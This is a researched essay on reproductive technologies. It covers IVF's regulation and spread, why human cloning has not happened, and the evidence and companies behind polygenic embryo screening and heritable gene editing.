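In the United States, federal rules prohibited the health department from funding research on human IVF until an Ethics Advisory Board had advised on it. The board held 11 public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions. In May 1979 it found IVF research ethically acceptable, and Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported that federal funding might result. But the department never acted on the advice and let the board lapse in 1980, after which no project could get the approval it needed. Congress removed the approval requirement in 1993, but since 1996 it has forbidden federal spending on research that destroys embryos.

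American IVF clinics grew without federal research money because patients paid for treatment. The federal government could keep refusing to fund research because the refusal left few voters without treatment. A country can therefore be one of the largest users of a technology while its government refuses to fund research on it.

Britain argued about IVF for longer and eventually set up a licensing system. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock sat from 1982 to 1984 and recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation. Many members of Parliament were appalled. In 1985 one of them, Enoch Powell, introduced a bill to ban embryo research, and it nearly passed. Robert Winston, a fertility specialist who later led a rival team, thought such proposals might have ended IVF in Britain (Winston (2013), in *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*).

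Britain came close to banning embryo research seven years after the first IVF birth, when doctors already knew that IVF could produce healthy children. By then opponents were worried about what scientists would do with embryos, and a better success rate could not address that concern. Scientists responded with a campaign, promising that embryo research would help parents avoid passing on genetic diseases (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011, *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*). The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 allowed both treatment and research under licence.

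### Success rates and prices

Clinics have reported success in different ways, so the figures below give only a rough idea of the change. The British figures come from ScienceAlert and the American ones from Contemporary OB/GYN (2024).

| Place and date | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oldham, 1969–78 | Live births per embryo transfer | 1.8% |
| Britain, 1990s | Pregnancy rate with frozen embryos | 7% |
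| Britain, 2021 | Pregnancy rate with frozen embryos | 36% |
| United States, 2022, patients under 35 | Live births per intended egg retrieval | 43.1% |
| United States, 2022, patients over 42 | Live births per intended egg retrieval | 3.2% |

Several improvements contributed to these numbers. Doctors in Melbourne found ways to ripen several eggs without losing the pregnancy. Ultrasound let doctors collect eggs under local anaesthetic, and from 1992 they could inject a single sperm into an egg, which helped many infertile men. Better freezing let clinics transfer one embryo at a time and keep the rest, which made IVF safer because twins and triplets are often born early.

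IVF has not become cheap. ScienceAlert describes it as cheaper than it was two decades ago but gives no prices. American clinics commonly charge more than $10,000 per cycle, and many patients need several cycles. David Adamson, who chairs the international committee that collects IVF data, calls it "expensive and complex" and says it is largely out of reach in many parts of the world without public funding (Lyne, in *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million*). Researchers have tested a much simpler laboratory system that needs no special gas supply, and in one trial seven healthy babies were born from 23 transferred embryos. For most patients, though, IVF has become affordable only where the state or an insurer pays.

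IVF has still spread widely. Adamson and colleagues (2025) estimate that between about 10 and 13 million children were born by IVF and related methods from 1978 to 2018, and preliminary data suggest another 3 to 4 million since. Births rose fastest after about 2000. American clinics reported 95,860 IVF babies in 2023, or 2.6% of all US births (ASRM, *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born*, 2025), and 100,158 in 2024 (ASRM, *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF*, 2026). The country had 3,628,934 births in 2024 (Martin, Hamilton and Osterman, *Births in the United States, 2024*, 2025), so the IVF share was about 2.8%.

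### Acceptance came before reliability

In the 1969 Harris survey, most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", according to the journalist Ronald Bailey, who concludes that revulsion "swiftly gave way to approval". Gallup found 60% in favour and 28% opposed in August 1978, but the wording of its question probably accounts for some of that support. According to Kiefer, Gallup asked whether people opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let infertile couples have a child.

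Support changed less in later polls. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. In a May 2024 Gallup poll reported by Beliefnet, 82% of Americans said IVF was morally acceptable and 10% said it was wrong.

Most of the public support therefore existed by 1981, when there were at most a few dozen IVF children and the great majority of attempts failed. The MRC had also changed its mind by then. Both the public and the council had learned that IVF could produce a normal baby, and neither waited for it to become reliable in the sense that an attempt would probably succeed. Higher success rates came later and, together with public funding, help to explain why use grew so much after 2000.

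The illustration with ten actors suggests why people accepted such poor odds. A couple who badly wanted a child had a great deal to gain from success (a large B) and, once the fear of deformed babies had faded, much less to lose from failure (a small L). Even a chance of a few per cent could seem worth the price to those who could afford it.

### Costa Rica and Italy

Two countries restricted IVF long after most others had accepted it. Costa Rica authorised IVF in 1995, and 15 children were born there through it before the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court struck down the authorisation in March 2000. The judges held that human life begins at conception and that IVF destroyed embryos, but said a better technique might remove their objection.

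Nine couples challenged the ban, and in *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012) the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour. It held that an embryo outside the womb was not a person under the American Convention on Human Rights, and that the ban did the most harm to people who could not afford treatment abroad. Costa Rica's legislature failed to pass a law replacing the ban. The president authorised IVF by decree in September 2015, but the constitutional chamber annulled the decree. In February 2016 the Inter-American Court ordered that the decree stay in force.

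Other countries influenced this result by permitting IVF themselves. Most member states did so, and the court took this as evidence of how they understood the Convention. Each country that allowed IVF therefore made a ban slightly harder to defend, even though no rival was gaining an advantage over Costa Rica.

Italy is a better test of the claim about richer holdouts because it is rich. Its clinics had offered IVF for about two decades, with little regulation, when Parliament passed Law 40 in 2004. Under it, doctors could create no more than three embryos at a time and had to transfer all of them at once. The law also banned donated eggs and sperm and, with narrow exceptions, the freezing of embryos. IVF remained legal, but these rules made it less effective and increased the risk of triplets. Many couples went to Spain or Switzerland for treatment.

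A referendum in June 2005 could have repealed much of Italy's law, but it failed because only about a quarter of voters took part and it needed half to be valid. The Constitutional Court then struck down the three-embryo limit in 2009 and the ban on donors in 2014, and in 2015 it opened IVF to fertile couples who carry serious genetic diseases. In 2025 it upheld the exclusion of single women. In Australia, by contrast, single women and same-sex couples now account for about 17% of treatment cycles.

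Both countries began restricting IVF when it was already well established, which the claim does not predict. The restrictions were mostly lifted within about fifteen years, under pressure from patients who went to court. There is little sign that either government feared falling behind its neighbours.

### Whether IVF is typical

Writers who expect people to accept a new reproductive technology often point to IVF, as The Conversation does for gene editing. The comparison is weaker for technologies that lack some of IVF's advantages.

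One advantage of IVF was private demand, which a technology that only states can use lacks. About one in ten British families was thought to be childless in 1978, and infertile couples had been writing to Edwards for years. They could be treated at a small private clinic without persuading a government to adopt IVF.

IVF also seemed to have no victim once the children proved healthy. People who regard embryos as persons disagree, and for them a higher success rate does not remove the wrong. The American board of 1979 had considered the loss of embryos and noted an estimate that only 37% of those conceived naturally survive to birth. Supporters can argue from this that IVF adds little to the losses that occur in nature, though opponents reply that these losses do not justify destroying embryos deliberately. Americans are still split over the morality of destroying frozen embryos, according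 to the same poll that found 82% in favour of IVF.

IVF's successes were also much easier to see than its failures. Louise Brown was on front pages around the world, and 93% of Americans had heard of her within two weeks of her birth. When an attempt failed, few people outside the woman's family knew, and Elder and Johnson did not publish their full count of the Oldham attempts until 37 years after Brown was born. By contrast, the heart surgeons of 1968 failed publicly, and their patients' deaths helped persuade most of them to stop.

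## Human cloning: routine in animals, unused in people

Private fertility clinics have many of the tools for cloning a person, as the National Academies warned the American government in *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002). Companies clone dogs and cattle for paying customers. Yet nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. In *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely was more surprised that nobody had announced plans to make one since scientists learned to clone human embryos in 2013.

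### How nuclear transfer works

The usual method is nuclear transfer. A technician takes an egg at the stage when a sperm would normally fertilise it and removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all the egg's DNA. The technician then places a body cell, such as a skin cell, from the animal to be copied next to the emptied egg. According to Oxford University Press, electric pulses fuse the two cells and start the egg dividing. After about five days, a successful embryo is a blastocyst, a ball of roughly 64 to 200 cells. Its inner cells will form the body, and its outer layer will form much of the placenta. The last step is to place the embryo in a womb. Researchers who only want stem cells take the embryo apart instead.

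Most cloning attempts fail because an adult cell has shut down the genes it doesn't need. Its DNA has to return to an embryonic state, and Learn.Genetics' *The History of Cloning* explains that this reset is often incomplete.

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland on 5 July 1996. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues announced her birth the following February. They had made 277 embryos, of which 29 developed far enough to transfer and one became a lamb, according to the National Academies' *Animal Reproductive Cloning Data Tables on Reproductive Cloning Efficiency and Defects*. By 2001 scientists had also cloned mice, pigs, goats and cattle.

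Cloning then became a small business. Greely reports that several firms clone pets and livestock, and that a champion polo team has played on cloned ponies. The firms say their methods keep improving, but in the scientific literature only 1% to 3% of attempts lead to a live birth in most mammals, and 5% to 20% in cattle. A business can survive on such rates because customers pay for one healthy animal and never see the embryos, surrogate mothers and newborn animals affected by the failures.

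### Monkeys

Primates were much harder to clone. In 2003 researchers reported making 716 cloned embryos of rhesus monkeys, all with the wrong number of chromosomes. Removing the nucleus had also removed proteins that the egg needs to divide its chromosomes correctly. Dartmouth Medical School's *Failures in Primate Cloning May Signal Impossibility of Reproductive Cloning, Scientists Find* (2003) suggested that nobody might ever clone a monkey or a person this way. According to the Progress Educational Trust, one of the researchers, Gerald Schatten, hoped this "natural obstacle" would give governments time to pass laws.

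The obstacle lasted 15 years, until a group in Shanghai led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu announced in 2018 the birth of two long-tailed macaques cloned from the cells of a fetus. Slashdot's *Two Twin Long-Tailed Macaque Monkeys Are the First Primates Cloned* reports that the group made 109 embryos and transferred 79 of them to 21 surrogates, which resulted in six pregnancies. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes how the group cloned a gene-edited macaque a year later.

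The same method failed in rhesus monkeys. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the transfer of 484 cloned embryos to 96 surrogates. Only one infant was born alive, and it died within a day. The researchers found that certain genes in the clones had lost chemical marks that normally keep one parent's copy switched off. The clones' placentas were also unusually thick, and some had heavy calcium deposits.

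To give the clone a different placenta, the group then fertilised eggs in the ordinary way, grew them into blastocysts and replaced the inner cells with those of a cloned embryo. From 113 cloned embryos, they rebuilt and transferred 11. One surrogate lost twins on day 106, but another gave birth to a healthy male, who was more than two years old when the paper appeared.

| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Live births | Births per embryo transferred |
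|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018 | 79 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Gene-edited macaques, 2019 | 325 | 5 | 1.5% |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method, 2024 | 484 | 1, died within a day | 0.2% |
| Rhesus monkeys, new placenta, 2024 | 11 | 1 | 9.1% |

The apparent breakthrough in the last row rests on a single birth. In people, the new method would also use up a normally fertilised embryo for every clone transferred, so even if it made cloning safer, it would strengthen the objections of anyone who thinks embryos have moral status.

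### The clones of 2002

Soon after Dolly, several people said they would clone a human. Richard Seed, a physicist, announced plans but seems to have done nothing. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos promised a clone within two years. Both later said they had started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

In 1997 the Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had told them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid, which ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped it. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it was claiming 14 clones.

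Few people believed Clonaid, partly because it refused independent tests, citing the families' privacy. Comparing a child's DNA with the donor's would have settled the matter. The claim was also technically implausible, because Clonaid would have had to be a decade ahead of the world's best laboratories. Cloned human embryos in other laboratories were dying after a few divisions. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported success in 2004, but his results were fraudulent. In 2013, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon finally grew cloned human embryos long enough to obtain stem cells, and did not try to start a pregnancy.

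The people who volunteered in 2002 to be the first to try human cloning had no working method. They have since stopped talking about it publicly, even though a method now sometimes works in monkeys.

### What the law forbids

American politicians mostly agreed that cloning children should be banned, but they failed to outlaw it. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning in July 2002 but split 10 to 7 over a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research. Congress divided in the same way, and each side preferred no law to the other side's. The House passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. A rival bill to ban only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb failed by 204 votes to 213 in 2007.

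The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that in 2015 seven states banned all human cloning, ten banned only its use to make children, and more than half had no law on the subject. It also describes a 1998 letter in which the FDA asserted that anyone wishing to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions.

More than thirty countries had banned every form of human cloning by 2005. That year the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration calling on its members to prohibit "all forms of human cloning" incompatible with human dignity and the protection of life. Eighty-four countries voted for it. Britain, which had explicitly permitted cloning for research since 2001, voted against. Greely notes that many other countries have never passed a ban.

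### Why nobody has tried

The threat of prison or disgrace probably restrains the scientists with the necessary skill, because they have careers to lose. In a 2014 Gallup poll, Americans rated only marital infidelity as less acceptable than cloning people. But one billionaire and one clinic in a permissive country would be enough to produce a clone. Bans and disapproval also don't explain why the announcements stopped. Greely points out that the law had barely changed since the days of Seed and Clonaid, when the same disapproval seemed to attract publicity-seekers.

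The danger to mothers and children explains more of why cloning is unused in people. If the usual rhesus monkey experiment were repeated in women with the same results, 96 surrogates would have 22 pregnancies and one baby, who would die within a day. Clones of other species often die late in pregnancy or soon after birth, and some pregnancies endanger the mother. One survey of cloned cattle found defects in a median of 44% of the animals.

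A low success rate alone did not stop the heart surgeons of 1968 or Edwards and Steptoe, whose IVF success rate was slightly worse than that of macaque cloning in 2018. But the surgeons' patients were already dying, and a failed IVF transfer usually ended without a child who could be harmed, whereas cloning may produce a child who is born ill.

Danger also doesn't explain why there has been so little interest in human cloning since 2018. The Center for Genetics and Society thought the controversy had faded partly because nobody could clone primates, and expected the old arguments for cloning humans to return once someone succeeded. Two years later, Greely still hadn't found anyone who planned to clone a human.

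Perhaps almost nobody wants a clone. Most people who cannot conceive want a child, and IVF or donated eggs and sperm can usually provide one. If both partners carry the gene for a disease such as Tay-Sachs, they could avoid having a child with the disease by cloning one of themselves, but they can also use a donor or test their embryos. The New Atlantis concludes that these alternatives make cloning for this purpose less likely. It also mentions a student who said she would prefer cloning, if it were safe, to using a stranger's sperm. Some people share her preference, and some parents want to replace a dead child, but they are probably too few to support many clinics.

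Medical researchers also lost much of their interest in cloning. They had wanted cloned embryos as a source of cells that a patient's body would not reject. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed how to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, and a year later he and James Thomson separately did the same with human cells. The technique needs no eggs or embryos. It now even gets some of the publicity that would have gone to cloning. In July 2026 the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson said he had cloned himself, but he had a dish of reprogrammed cells, as Landymore (2026) explains in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*.

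Cost seems the least important obstacle. Egg donors in the United States typically receive about $5,000 per cycle. If each supplied a dozen eggs, the 113 eggs needed to repeat the successful rhesus experiment would cost about $50,000. Laboratory work and seven surrogate mothers would add much more, but a billionaire could easily afford the total.

There may be a new kind of demand for human cloning, as a source of replacement organs. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the Californian company R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup bodies that could supply a kidney or liver, according to an extract on the Center for Genetics and Society's site. R3 replied that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) points out that R3 did not say in its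 reply whether the report was accurate. The alternatives that now meet most of the demand for cloning, such as sperm donation, would not meet this one.

### If cloning became safe

The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the restraint. They would imply different outcomes if scientists could clone monkeys about as safely as doctors now perform IVF.

| Main reason for the absence of clones | What should happen once cloning is safe in monkeys |
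|---|---|
| Bans and disapproval | Few clones where the law is strict, but customers travel to clinics in countries without a ban |
| Danger | Announcements resume, a first birth follows within a few years, other clinics copy it, and richer countries come under pressure to lift their bans |
| Lack of demand | A handful of births at most, few travellers, and little use even where cloning is legal |

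Only the second row matches the claim that restraint ends when a technology becomes reliable. The most useful evidence would be whether people travel abroad for cloning, as Italians and Costa Ricans did for IVF when their own countries restricted it. If clinics in a permissive country offered safe cloning and hardly anyone came, bans elsewhere could not be the main reason people don't use it.

Human cloning cannot yet test the claim, because cloning is not reliable in any primate. The absence of human clones is therefore not evidence against the claim, and it is not evidence for it either, since we do not know whether clinics would rush to offer a safe method. The silence Greely notes among would-be cloners hints at weak demand, but people may simply be waiting for better odds. Almost three decades of restraint since Dolly show that people can leave alone a dangerous technology that few want,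 but not that a ban would hold against a safe one that many wanted.

Refraining from cloning people may itself keep the method from becoming reliable. The theologian Paul Ramsey argued against IVF in 1972 on the grounds that a child who does not yet exist cannot volunteer for an experiment, and so "we cannot morally get to know how to perfect this technique." The same argument applies to cloning. Monkeys can provide some of the evidence, and the National Academies wanted to see either abnormalities in cloned animals, including primates, fall to the level seen in existing fertility treatment, or proof that humans are different. But the first human pregnancies would still be experiments. A clinic that went ahead without the primate evidence, as Edwards and Steptoe did with IVF, could make the method look reliable within a few years, or discredit it if even one child were badly harmed.

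Some restraint would end almost automatically if human cloning became safe. The FDA cited safety as its reason for refusing permission. The National Academies recommended reviewing the scientific case for a ban within five years. However, they would reconsider the ban itself only if the method was likely to be safe and effective and a broad national debate also supported doing so.

*The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), published in The New Atlantis, makes the most thorough case for permanent restraint. It is a report by the Witherspoon Council, a group of mostly conservative scholars. The Council accepts that safety would matter less to the debate if the method improved, but it has other objections. A clone would have only one direct genetic ancestor, who might also be raising the child. The parents would have chosen the child's entire genome and might expect the child to repeat the life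 of the person copied. The Council thinks this would turn having children into a kind of manufacture, however healthy the children were. Defenders of cloning reply that identical twins share a genome and still become separate people. The Council answers that twins grow up together, whereas a clone would grow up in the shadow of someone older.

Better success rates would not weaken these objections, but fewer people might find them persuasive. Robert Edwards suggested in 2001 that people could come to accept cloning as an infertility treatment, just as they had accepted IVF. The Council rejects this comparison as a moral argument, but it also warns that cloning may not "forever remain anathema" because Americans value personal choice so highly. It wants Congress to ban cloning while most people still support a ban.

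## Choosing and editing embryos

Polygenic screening and heritable editing give parents some control over a child's genome, though less than cloning, which would settle all of it in advance. Polygenic screening ranks the embryos from an IVF cycle by the combined effect of many small genetic differences, and the parents then choose which one to implant. American companies have sold it since about 2020. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants. Only three children are known to have been born from edited embryos. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited those embryos, and he went to prison.

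### What screening can gain

Clinics have long tested embryos for missing or extra chromosomes and for diseases caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Height, intelligence and the risk of diabetes depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the genomes of very large numbers of adults, then add the effects up into a polygenic score. To score an embryo, a clinic removes five to ten cells from the embryo's outer layer and a laboratory reads their DNA.

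The expected gain in IQ follows from a short calculation. Let r² be the share of the variation in IQ that a score predicts in the population, where the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(r²/2). The best of n embryos lies on average c(n) standard deviations above the mean, where c is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The average gain over choosing at random is therefore

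15 × √(r²/2) × c(n).

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos, which corresponds to an r² of 0.5. Choosing the best of ten would then add 11.5 points. They expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects on society over 50 years. They expected much larger effects if scientists learned to make eggs from stem cells, because couples could then choose among far more embryos.

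Later estimates are lower, mostly because they use existing scores. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis that extends Shulman and Bostrom's work, estimates a maximum gain of 9 points from scores based on common variants and a gain of about 3 from the best score of 2016. Karavani and colleagues found a similar gain in a 2019 paper in *Cell*, according to Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company Herasight claims a larger gain.

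| Estimate | Embryos | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, assuming a much better score | 10 | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, ceiling for common variants | 10 | 9 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, best score of 2016 | 10 | about 3 |
| Karavani and colleagues, technology of 2019 | 10 | 3 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, 2016 score after losses during IVF | as in two groups of real patients | 0.39 and 0.68 |
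| Herasight's own estimate, 2025 | 5 | 6 |

Losses during IVF reduce the gain so much because the top-ranked embryo may not survive freezing or may not implant, and the parents then have to use the second- or third-ranked one. Most cycles also yield closer to five embryos than ten.

By the formula, the gain of 6 IQ points that Herasight claims from choosing among five embryos would require a score that predicts about 24% of the variation in IQ. A gain of 3 points from ten embryos requires only 3 or 4%. Scores have improved since 2019, so Herasight's claim is possible. Astral Codex Ten, whose author discloses a conflict of interest, finds the claim credible partly because the geneticist Alex Young, whom critics of the industry had cited as an authority, endorses Herasight's research. But Young works with the company, so his endorsement is not independent.

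Its competitor Nucleus advertises a 14-point IQ gap between a couple's embryos, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup* (Komando, 2026). If that is the gap between the embryos with the lowest and highest predicted IQs, choosing the highest would be expected to add only about 7 points over choosing at random.

A score can also predict poorly within a family even if it predicts well across the population. Some variants are more common in prosperous families but don't make anybody cleverer, and a score trained on the whole population counts them as if they did. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the score can't help the parents choose. Companies can check for this by testing whether a score predicts differences between adult siblings, and Herasight says it does this. Ancestry also affects accuracy, because most of the data comes from people of European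 descent. For a couple with five embryos and no family history of diabetes, Herasight reports a 47% cut in diabetes risk for Europeans and 29% for Africans.

The gains for disease are easier to defend. Genomic Prediction, the first company in the business, says that choosing the best of five embryos lowers the chance of type 2 diabetes from 30% to 20%. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) found, in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, that implanting the embryo with the lowest risk helps far more than only avoiding those with very high risk. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing cycles* (2026), a study of breast cancer scores, found that the embryo with the best score and the one that looked healthiest under a microscope typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in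 score ranking. It concludes that clinics should not routinely use such scores on their own.

Nobody has checked any of these predictions against how screened embryos turn out as adults, because the first screened baby was born in 2020. Most of the evidence still comes from modelling, according to *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review. The companies selling screening therefore won't be able to demonstrate its reliability directly for decades, at least for intelligence and the diseases of middle age.

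### Who sells screening, and to whom

In 2021 Genomic Prediction announced the first baby born from an embryo it had screened, and Orchid entered the market in 2023. Both sold predictions of disease risk but refused to rank embryos by height or intelligence. In 2025 Nucleus began predicting these traits from raw data, which Genomic Prediction's customers could forward to it. Genomic Prediction thus helped its customers get predictions that it refused to sell itself. Herasight launched a rival service about a month later, but it had been preparing in secret and, like the American heart surgeons of 1967, had probably made its decision earlier rather than copying a competitor.

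Live Science (2026) named the same two companies as sellers of intelligence testing. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Nucleus now says it screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts traits. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, calls screening a mass-market product and has advertised it on the New York subway. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, a hostile account of his company, reports that he also likes to point out that people once feared test-tube babies.

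Few people have bought this kind of screening so far. Shine's *Embryo genetic screening is commercial, and for the rich* cites an estimate that the world had hundreds of screened children in 2025, most of them born to Silicon Valley executives, investors and entrepreneurs. By comparison, American clinics alone reported more than 100,000 IVF babies in 2024.

Price is part of the explanation. Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 for five embryos, while Herasight charges up to $50,000. Customers also need IVF, which costs $15,000 to $20,000 per cycle in the United States. Shine puts the typical total at $50,000 to $200,000. Reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper since 2000, but the price of American IVF has barely fallen in 25 years. For a fertile couple, screening also means weeks of hormone injections and minor surgery for the woman. David Sable, an investor and former fertility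 doctor quoted by Majalla, thinks the whole process could eventually cost about $15,000 and that the fertility market could then grow more than tenfold.

Many people say they would use screening if those obstacles disappeared. Nearly three-quarters of Americans would screen for common diseases if they were already having IVF. In a 2023 survey in *Science*, 43% of IVF participants said they would use screening to improve a child's chance of entering an elite university if it were safe and free. Nobody can yet get screening at the price these answers assume.

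### Whether other countries are following

So far, the first people to use embryo screening have been wealthy customers in the United States, who began while it was expensive and unproven. The rich therefore have no poorer group of early users to follow. The countries still holding out are mostly rich too.

*Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) compares the rules in ten countries with many IVF patients. Only the United States clearly allows clinics to select embryos by polygenic score, and it accounted for about 7% of the ten countries' IVF cycles in 2019. Britain's regulator has declared the practice unlawful. Ishii judges that Russia may permit it for disease, and that China, Japan, Spain, France, Germany, Italy and Australia probably do not permit it. Bostrom had predicted that countries that held out against selection would follow those that adopted it, and had named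 China as a country that might promote it.

Professional societies have also withheld their support. Europe's main society for reproductive medicine does not support clinical use, and societies for human, psychiatric and behavioural genetics have condemned it. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that professional bodies call the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Astral Codex Ten replies that the societies' statements are vague, and that a score can be worth having without being perfect. Many doctors have reservations and are less interested than their patients.

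Some countries may still lift their bans. Germany and Italy once prohibited all genetic testing of embryos, then allowed it for serious genetic disease after court rulings or public deliberation. Ishii thinks most legislators will follow Britain's prohibition for now, but that some countries might later accept polygenic screening for disease. Even in Britain, clinics can obtain more genetic information than they have a medical use for, and in *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) asks where to draw the line between information and selection. A ban on choosing embryos will be harder to enforce if parents already have the data.

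Rivalry between nations has not yet visibly affected the spread of embryo selection and editing. Willy and Faria (2025) argue in *Techno-natalism* that countries adopting reproductive technologies will gain a geopolitical advantage if the technologies prove safe and effective, but they accept that the effect on whole populations is limited today.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR-Cas9, in which a short guide molecule steers a protein to a chosen stretch of DNA and the protein cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the cut, often disabling the gene. A court later revealed that a third edited child had been born.

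Other scientists were outraged. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. He had forged ethics documents and misled doctors into unknowingly implanting edited embryos, so the conviction does not show how a court would treat someone who was open about the procedure.

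In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. An international commission set out in 2020 what researchers would have to show before anyone tried again, and the organisers of a 2023 summit in London said that nobody had yet shown that heritable editing was safe. In May 2025 the leaders of three gene and cell therapy organisations wrote that the necessary research would "take much more than a decade".

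### Off-target edits and mosaicism

CRISPR editing can go wrong in several ways. It may cut a similar-looking place elsewhere in the genome, which researchers call an off-target edit. It may also cut the right place, but the cell may then insert or delete the wrong DNA letters, or even lose a whole chromosome. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites a 2020 study in which nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of off-target edits.

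Mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells have different DNA, is harder to deal with. An embryo starts to divide about a day after fertilisation, and mosaicism can result if the editing tool is still working then or misses some cells. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may carry the correct edit when others do not. The 2020 commission found it "difficult to envision" a method that could confirm the edit in every cell before implantation. A mistake could also pass to the child's children.

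Newer tools solve part of the problem. Base editing swaps one DNA letter for another, and prime editing rewrites a short stretch. Neither cuts both strands of the DNA. In body cells, researchers have reduced unwanted insertions and deletions from prime editing to fewer than one in 500 edits.

In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported base editing in human embryos that nobody intended to implant. The edited embryos had no chromosomal abnormalities or large deletions, and few small errors. But they survived only if the team delivered the editor as a protein, and stopped developing if it used RNA instead. Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, meaning that their cells didn't all carry the same edits. The team thinks it could prevent this by editing earlier, between five and twelve hours after fertilisation, but it calls clinical use "premature".

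Base editing makes each edit cleaner but doesn't ensure that every cell receives it, a problem called mosaicism. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who used to edit embryos in Oregon, told Undark that a company could probably solve mosaicism for particular diseases within a few years, at great expense.

Two companies that sell embryo screening were also involved in Columbia's editing experiment. Genomic Prediction helped pay for it, and a Nucleus executive co-authored the paper, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

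### The companies

Mikhalchenko says that in six years of working in the field he saw no sign of anyone pushing embryo editing towards clinics, until several companies appeared in 2025.

One was Bootstrap Bio in California, whose co-founder Chase Denecke wanted to go beyond preventing disease and "make peoples' lives actually better", as NPR (2025) reported. Another was the Manhattan Project in New York, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, which the entrepreneur Cathy Tie founded with Eriona Hysolli to prevent genetic disease. Neither lasted long. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating in late 2025, and Tie announced in March 2026 that Manhattan Genomics had closed because of a conflict between its founders. The Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. There is no sign that public opposition closed either company.

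Preventive, in San Francisco, has more money. It raised $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to Sharma, in *This startup wants to edit embryos, and tech giants are paying for it*. The company says it wants to find out whether the newest gene editors can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Its team includes a co-inventor of prime editing.

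Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, launched in March 2026. In a statement, the company says it will work only in the United States, do only research for now, and concentrate on reducing mosaicism and checking for off-target edits. On 29 September, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* that the company was testing its method on cells in New York.

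The medical market for editing is small. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can use IVF and implant an embryo that did not inherit it. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child related to both parents when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. The 2020 commission thought there might be up to 200 such couples with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia in India, and possibly thousands with sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa. The medical need is therefore greater in poorer countries than in the richer ones where the investors are.

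Some investors and entrepreneurs want to go beyond preventing disease. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, said that editing embryos made sense only for enhancement, because screening already covers most disease. Several experts doubt that editing would work for intelligence, because each genetic variant contributes so little and researchers don't know which variants cause differences in intelligence.

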